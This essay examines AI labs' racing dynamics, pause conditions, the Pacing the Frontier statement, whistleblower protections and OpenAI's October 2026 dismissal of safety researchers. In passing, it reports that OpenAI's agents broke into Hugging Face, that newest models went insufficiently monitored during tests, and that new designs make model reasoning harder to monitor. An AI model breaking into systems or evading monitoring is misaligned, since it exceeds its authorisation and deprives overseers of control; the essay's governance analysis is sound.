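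He also suggests that companies compete on safety and reliability, which would reward work on understanding and controlling AI. Safety and reliability can conflict, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes can also do more without supervision. His last alternative is sabotage, like that used against Germany's heavy water supply and Iran's nuclear programme. He would not condone it today, and would leave it to governments alone, to use only against a party behaving recklessly.

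### If one lab stops alone

The strongest case against restraint is that a careful lab that stops will let a careless one take the lead. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

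Anthropic dropped a pledge from its policy for this reason in February 2026. It had promised to stop training if its AI reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group on AI governance, noted that the company had not lowered any existing protections, but described the group's first reaction as "rather negative".

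Saunders agrees that a lab cannot realistically shut down, and that shutting down wouldn't help. He thinks it could instead stop making its models more generally intelligent and work on products and on making models of fixed capability more reliable. This answers part of Anthropic's argument, because the lab would keep its income and staff and could continue safety research, at least on the models it had. But its rivals would still move ahead, and after a few years its safety research might concern models that nobody used.

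Whether that matters more than the danger of racing depends on how much worse the rivals are. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* says that everyone may be safer if all labs slow down together, but a lab that slows down alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. Commercial defeat does not in itself harm the world, so it doesn't belong in the inequality. In the earlier example, if Bob races and Alice holds back, her chance of winning falls to 40% and the overall risk is 14%. If she races too, the risk is 14.5%, so she should hold back even though she will probably lose. She should race if the risk from Bob winning is more than 10 percentage points higher than the risk from her winning. A lab that says it can't slow down alone therefore owes the public an estimate of that difference, and Anthropic gives none when it explains its change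 of policy.

### OpenAI's merge-and-assist clause

Saunders wrote in the post that OpenAI kept making grander plans while he saw no serious attempt to uphold Principles 3 to 6. He later qualified this, saying there had been one attempt at an alternative to racing, which went nowhere but deserved partial credit. He did not identify the attempt. He also mentioned the "merge and assist clause", though he thought it mostly unrealistic.

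In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. This is the kind of exit strategy Principle 3 describes, with a condition and a plan. It applies when the second term of the inequality is small, because a rival about as careful as you is not worth racing. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival met the description, and the commitment doesn't cover cases where the leading project is careless.

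OpenAI's current position on the Charter's stepping-aside clause is unclear. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that the company's new statement of principles does not mention stepping aside. Instead, Altman wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". However, the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who allowed it to restructure in 2025, require it to adopt the Charter. The group asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the clause and to explain how it would carry out that commitment.

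### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, staff at competing labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and policy tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

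The first 1,171 signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Jan Leike, once a leader of Saunders's team at OpenAI, signed as an Anthropic employee. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement as companies.

The workers wanted companies to be able to pause later, with a third party verifying that every company complied, but they did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Verification tools would serve Principle 4 as well as Principle 6, because a lab could see what its rivals were training instead of guessing. But asking for these tools requires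 little of a company, which can go on racing until they exist.

Lab leaders went further in describing the danger. Altman told reporters that pacing development was "in everyone's interest". In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Pachocki also thought the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences, an argument Kahn called circular. It is coherent if the defences arrive before the dangers they are meant to stop, but a lab that can't monitor its models well has little basis for promising that they will.

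The US government was less receptive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Axios reported. Under Principle 4, he would need evidence of what China was doing, and under Principle 6, he would need to have asked China whether it would pause. China also dismissed the American calls for pacing as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. A public dismissal is weak evidence of what China would accept in private talks, especially if the deal also bound American labs.

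Other politicians wanted the companies to act without waiting for the federal government. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to immediately agree on a pacing framework among themselves. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, doubted that the companies' lobbying matched their words, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

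### Published conditions for stopping

Some labs have published conditions for stopping, but these mostly concern how dangerous a model is, not the state of the race. The group Not For Private Gain reads OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as a commitment to stop further development once a model becomes Critical. The group noted that this commitment is missing from a second framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for violating the second framework.

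OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 shows that one lab can stop briefly without dropping out of the race. On 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold on its largest training run, it restarted the run without having updated the framework to specify what safeguards a Critical model needed. OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", yet it released Astra within weeks. However, a pause of a few weeks is little evidence of how far a year-long pause would set a lab back.

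Anthropic's conditions now depend partly on other companies. Its policy includes a threshold for AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at up to five times their cost, or that helps to double the pace of AI progress. Once it reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans measures such as comprehensive logs of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports. It recommends that every developer at this stage make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It has made further commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. These resemble Saunders's exit strategy, because rivals can see what they could get in return for restraint.

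OpenAI has since moved towards conditions that would apply to all companies developing frontier AI. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. Two months later, Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits that would use perplexity (how well a model predicts text) as a common measure, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026).

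On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted analysis by ai-today.org, found that OpenAI had not specified the first threshold or the evidence a lab would need to pass it.

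## Accountability, leaving a lab and the right to warn

Principles 1 to 6 cover how a company should take risks and race. The last two are about what an employee should do when the company won't listen. Principle 7 is to give no power to unaccountable people or structures. Principle 8 is to notice when you can't uphold your own principles.

### Handing over power

Saunders illustrates Principle 7 with the letter that Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, warning him that an atomic bomb might be possible. He writes that they held the power over the idea at that point. They might not have been able to keep it secret, but they could choose whether to press the government to make it a priority. A huge industrial project does not start just because somebody has had the idea. Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb, he "would have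 done nothing".

By 1945 neither man had any say in how the United States would use the weapon. Szilárd's petition asked President Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender and give it a chance to accept them before dropping an atomic bomb. It never reached him. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, responded by looking for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law.

The example fits the principle imperfectly. An elected president was about as accountable as anyone the two men could have approached, and Einstein's regret was over a mistaken belief about Germany, which Principle 4 covers better. But secrecy kept voters and most of Congress from judging the project, and Roosevelt died before anyone had to decide whether to use the bomb, so trusting him personally was not enough. Anyone handing over something powerful needs to know who will be able to object later, and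 whether people who can act on the objection will hear it. This includes researchers at AI labs, who cannot take back a training method by resigning.

### Staying or leaving

The warning signs for Principle 8 are mostly things an employee can see without first settling how dangerous the technology is:

- People keep you in the dark about important information.
- They isolate you from power.
- You see bad decisions that nobody corrects.
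- You don't trust the people in charge to behave responsibly, and see no way to hold them accountable.
- Nobody seriously considers plausible alternatives.

Saunders finds it hard to know what to do then, but thinks "the safest default option is to just leave". Some of the signs are ambiguous. A manager may keep a junior engineer out of a meeting for ordinary reasons. A well-connected researcher may also never feel isolated, even on a reckless project.

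Leaving also has a downside that grows as more people do it. According to Saunders, those who had left OpenAI by August 2024 included "many or all" of the people who had argued against releasing Critical systems. Each may have had good reasons to leave, but their departures left fewer people to make the argument next time. A rule consequentialist has to count this loss against a general rule of leaving.

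Leaving is only a default, and Saunders later conceded that the choice depends on your alternatives and your power. He suggested that someone could work at a lab while keeping in mind how likely a campaign for a pause would have to be to succeed before they would quit and endorse it. This is a personal version of the exit strategy he wants from labs, and it has the same weakness, because anyone who would rather stay can keep raising the chance of success they require.

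He also asked researchers to consider working in government or civil society before joining a lab. If all the talent goes to the labs, nobody else will be able to assess what they build. He planned to use his next job to help build that capacity instead of joining another lab.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He accused the leading labs of "gaming with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The title advises everyone at a frontier lab who puts safety first to leave, whereas Saunders makes leaving the default for people who have seen the warning signs.

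On the same day, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired made a good case for staying. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that people who work on safety see risks before anyone else. They called researchers inside the company "a frontline defense against things going wrong" and urged their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission. Their own work partly supports this. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, a job no outsider could have done. Jasmine Wang had coined the term "pacing", which was made popular by the *Pacing the Frontier* statement that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

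But seeing a risk early does not always help. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Altman in which twenty House Democrats, citing *The New York Times*, recounted one such case. Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The case for staying is therefore strongest for people whom the decision-makers listen to or cannot easily replace. An employee they ignore does much less good by staying, unless he or she can safely warn someone outside the company.

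### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

On 4 June 2024, Saunders and 12 other current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that the public doesn't, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked the companies to commit to four things:

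1. The company will not forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

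OpenAI's exit agreements clearly breached the first request, and the company had already begun to withdraw them. But money was only one of the pressures on staff. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #8*, Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, wrote that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She thought researchers held back criticism more because of confidentiality agreements, a lab's informal power to make life harder for a critic's colleagues, and their own wish to be neutral experts.

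Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal from OpenAI suggests why the second request includes anonymity. After a major security incident, he sent the board a memo about the company's weak defences against espionage, and received an official warning for it. OpenAI later fired him for leaking information in a document he had shared with outside researchers. By his account, which Mowshowitz summarised, the company told him that if he had not sent the memo, it would only have warned him for the leak.

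In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders separated the kinds of information an employee might reveal. Criticism that draws only on public facts or personal opinion reveals no secret, so a company has no good reason to forbid it. Confidential information is anything about the company that is not public. Trade secrets are confidential information that would help another organisation copy a system.

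Suppose people at a company openly tell each other that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. A broad confidentiality agreement would stop an employee from repeating these remarks outside the company, even though a rival would learn nothing from them about how the technology works. Under the third request, she could make them public. If her concern depended on a trade secret, she would have to take it to the board, a regulator or an independent body obliged to protect the secret.

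Saunders also gave examples of staff abusing these freedoms, such as an employee who uses a scheme for open discussion of safety to attack her manager. A harder problem is that the same fact can be both a trade secret and the reason for concern. If a lab designs a model whose reasoning people can no longer monitor, rivals would value the design, but the public would also need to know about it.

### Publishing after other channels fail

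The fourth request covers such cases and is the most contentious. In Saunders's example, an employee called Eve reports a concern through her company's anonymous process. The policy gives the company 30 days to say how it will address the concern. When she hears nothing, she talks to a reporter and reveals as little confidential information as she can. Eve would be wrong to ignore the process and post a rant on Twitter that gave away intellectual property.

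If the company has not replied after 30 days, the process has clearly failed. But the example does not cover a company that replies on day 29 to say that it has looked into the concern and disagrees. Eve might think the reply was a whitewash even if the company believed it had dealt with her concern properly, and the signatories did not say who would decide.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought the letter would let safety staff make disclosures "at will, based on their own judgement". He supported whistleblower protection in some form, but warned that a frontier lab's secrets could be dangerous in the wrong hands. He thought a narrower right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material would have been enough. He also thought staff already had a good arrangement, since lab leaders let them talk publicly about the dangers of AGI as long as they kept confidences. If staff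 claimed a right to break confidences, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and they would lose the chance to influence a launch.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had included her in discussions about launches, even though they knew she might delay or stop one, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that a company can welcome a dissenter into these discussions. But she was describing objections made inside the company, while Achiam was worried about people who might take what they heard to the press.

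Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, had a better answer to Achiam's narrower proposal. AI companies reassure the public mainly through voluntary commitments, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether a company keeps them. For example, a team applying OpenAI's Preparedness Framework might find that it had too little time to do the work properly. The evidence would be confidential, so a right to speak only about public information would not let anyone reveal that the company had broken its commitment.

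Mowshowitz took a position between them. He thought the first three requests should be uncontroversial but the fourth went too far, even though it did not give staff free rein. He did not believe any company's promise not to retaliate, and he expected the threat of leaks to do a lot of damage. He thought an employee in an extreme case should break the rules and accept the consequences, but that the company should at least not sue or blacklist them for sounding the alarm.

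This would deter frivolous leaks, but also an employee who saw a 5% chance of a disaster and could not be sure of being right. By the standards Saunders applies to companies, 5% is far too high to keep quiet about. If an outside body could examine such a concern in confidence, she would not have to choose between staying silent and going to the press. Mowshowitz agreed that companies, or at least OpenAI, would probably not create such a route unless they faced consequences for not doing so. This is the best argument for keeping some form of the fourth request.

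### What the law protects

Whistleblower law mostly protects people who report that someone has broken the law. In 2024, no law stopped a company from releasing a system it had graded Critical, so an employee who reported such a plan might not have been reporting anything illegal. Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees without charge, made the same point about unsafe conduct in general.

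The gap remains in federal law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe private-sector protections as a patchwork, generally tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing. They doubt that these protections would clearly have covered an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and told the government.

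California's SB 53 covers some of these warnings. Since January 2026 it has protected frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates, so Eve would have a right to an update within about 30 days.

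SB 53's protections have large gaps. They do not cover an engineer who comes across a danger outside her own job. Nor do they cover anyone who goes to a journalist or an independent safety group, so the law does not meet the third and fourth requests. The danger must also be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal standard of "substantial and specific" danger, which courts have not read as requiring a catastrophe.

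Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would apply that standard to AI companies. It would protect employees who report, inside or outside the company, what they reasonably believe is a danger to public health, public safety or national security. It would also bar contracts that force such disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

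Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The defence bill was still pending on 12 November, when Democrats were trying to remove an unrelated provision, as Ioanes (2026) reported in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*.

Even under a good statute, retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

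### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had "parted ways" with three people who, it said, had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. The three, Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni, had all recently posted about the dangers of AI. Balesni had put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. According to The Straits Times, Korbak had written on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

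The researchers told NPR that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). They defended themselves in more detail in a letter to the company's safety bodies. Korbak's contact with outsiders was part of the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI was still writing its policies for that work while it was under way. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had coordinated this with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

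Wang's explanation was that OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed the access when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three denied being the source of a news article about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the article had undermined their own efforts to limit such designs.

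OpenAI answered the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research, used disappearing messages. This is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since people use the setting for ordinary privacy, but it also deletes messages that might have cleared the researchers. They say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

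Both sides accept that at least Korbak and Balesni dealt with outsiders. They disagree about how clear the rules were and whether they allowed what the researchers did. In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, Constantin reported.

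The third request of the Right to Warn letter is the most relevant to this case. The signatories asked companies to let staff raise concerns with independent experts as long as they protected trade secrets. If the three shared only their worries, or confidential details that would not help a rival, OpenAI acted against this request. The request would not cover them if they shared trade secrets. The fourth request would apply only if they had gone public after other channels had failed, and they deny leaking anything. The first request covers retaliation through equity but does not mention dismissal.

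SB 53 would probably not have helped them either. It would not have covered even a warning of catastrophe if they had given it only to Greenblatt, who worked for neither OpenAI nor a government.

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far. METR is one of the groups that began assessing the company's models and safeguards in November. They also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. An agreed channel for such work would partly meet that request, and it would have given both sides a rule to refer to.
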